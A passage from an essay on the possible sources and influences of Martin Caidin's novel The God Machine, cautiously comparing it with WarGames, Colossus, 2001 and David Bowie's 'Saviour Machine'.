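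*WarGames* also had more immediate sources. Franklin places it after revelations that malfunctions and human errors at NORAD, the North American air defence command, had repeatedly come close to starting a nuclear war. Daily Dead suggests that *WarGames* might not exist without the *Colossus* film, but concedes that *2001* had already laid the groundwork. If three earlier works can each look like the model for *WarGames*, resemblance alone can't establish that any of them was. *WarGames* may in turn have influenced how *The God Machine* was marketed. The 1989 cover text on PaperBackSwap, which presents Rand as a hacker, appeared six years after the film had made teenage hackers famous.

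The blogger also thought of David Bowie's song "Saviour Machine" (1970), about a computer that ends war and then grows tired of its work. Bowie could have read Caidin's novel, published two years earlier, but he could as easily have taken the idea of a machine that brings world peace from *Colossus*.

Similar caution applies to whether Caidin borrowed from Jones. He had more than a year to read the American edition of *Colossus*, and both novels involve a secret computer project that escapes its makers' control. The radioactive moat around the computer in the *Colossus* film also resembles the lethal radioactive core in Caidin's novel. But radiation is an obvious way to keep saboteurs out, and two writers could easily have thought of it separately. A letter or interview in which Caidin discussed Jones would be much better evidence, but none is known.

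No AI safety author is known to have cited *The God Machine* either, although a passing mention would be easy to miss. Spencer's 1998 post, part of an argument about spaceflight and *The Six Million Dollar Man*, comes closest to a modern discussion of the novel's central idea.
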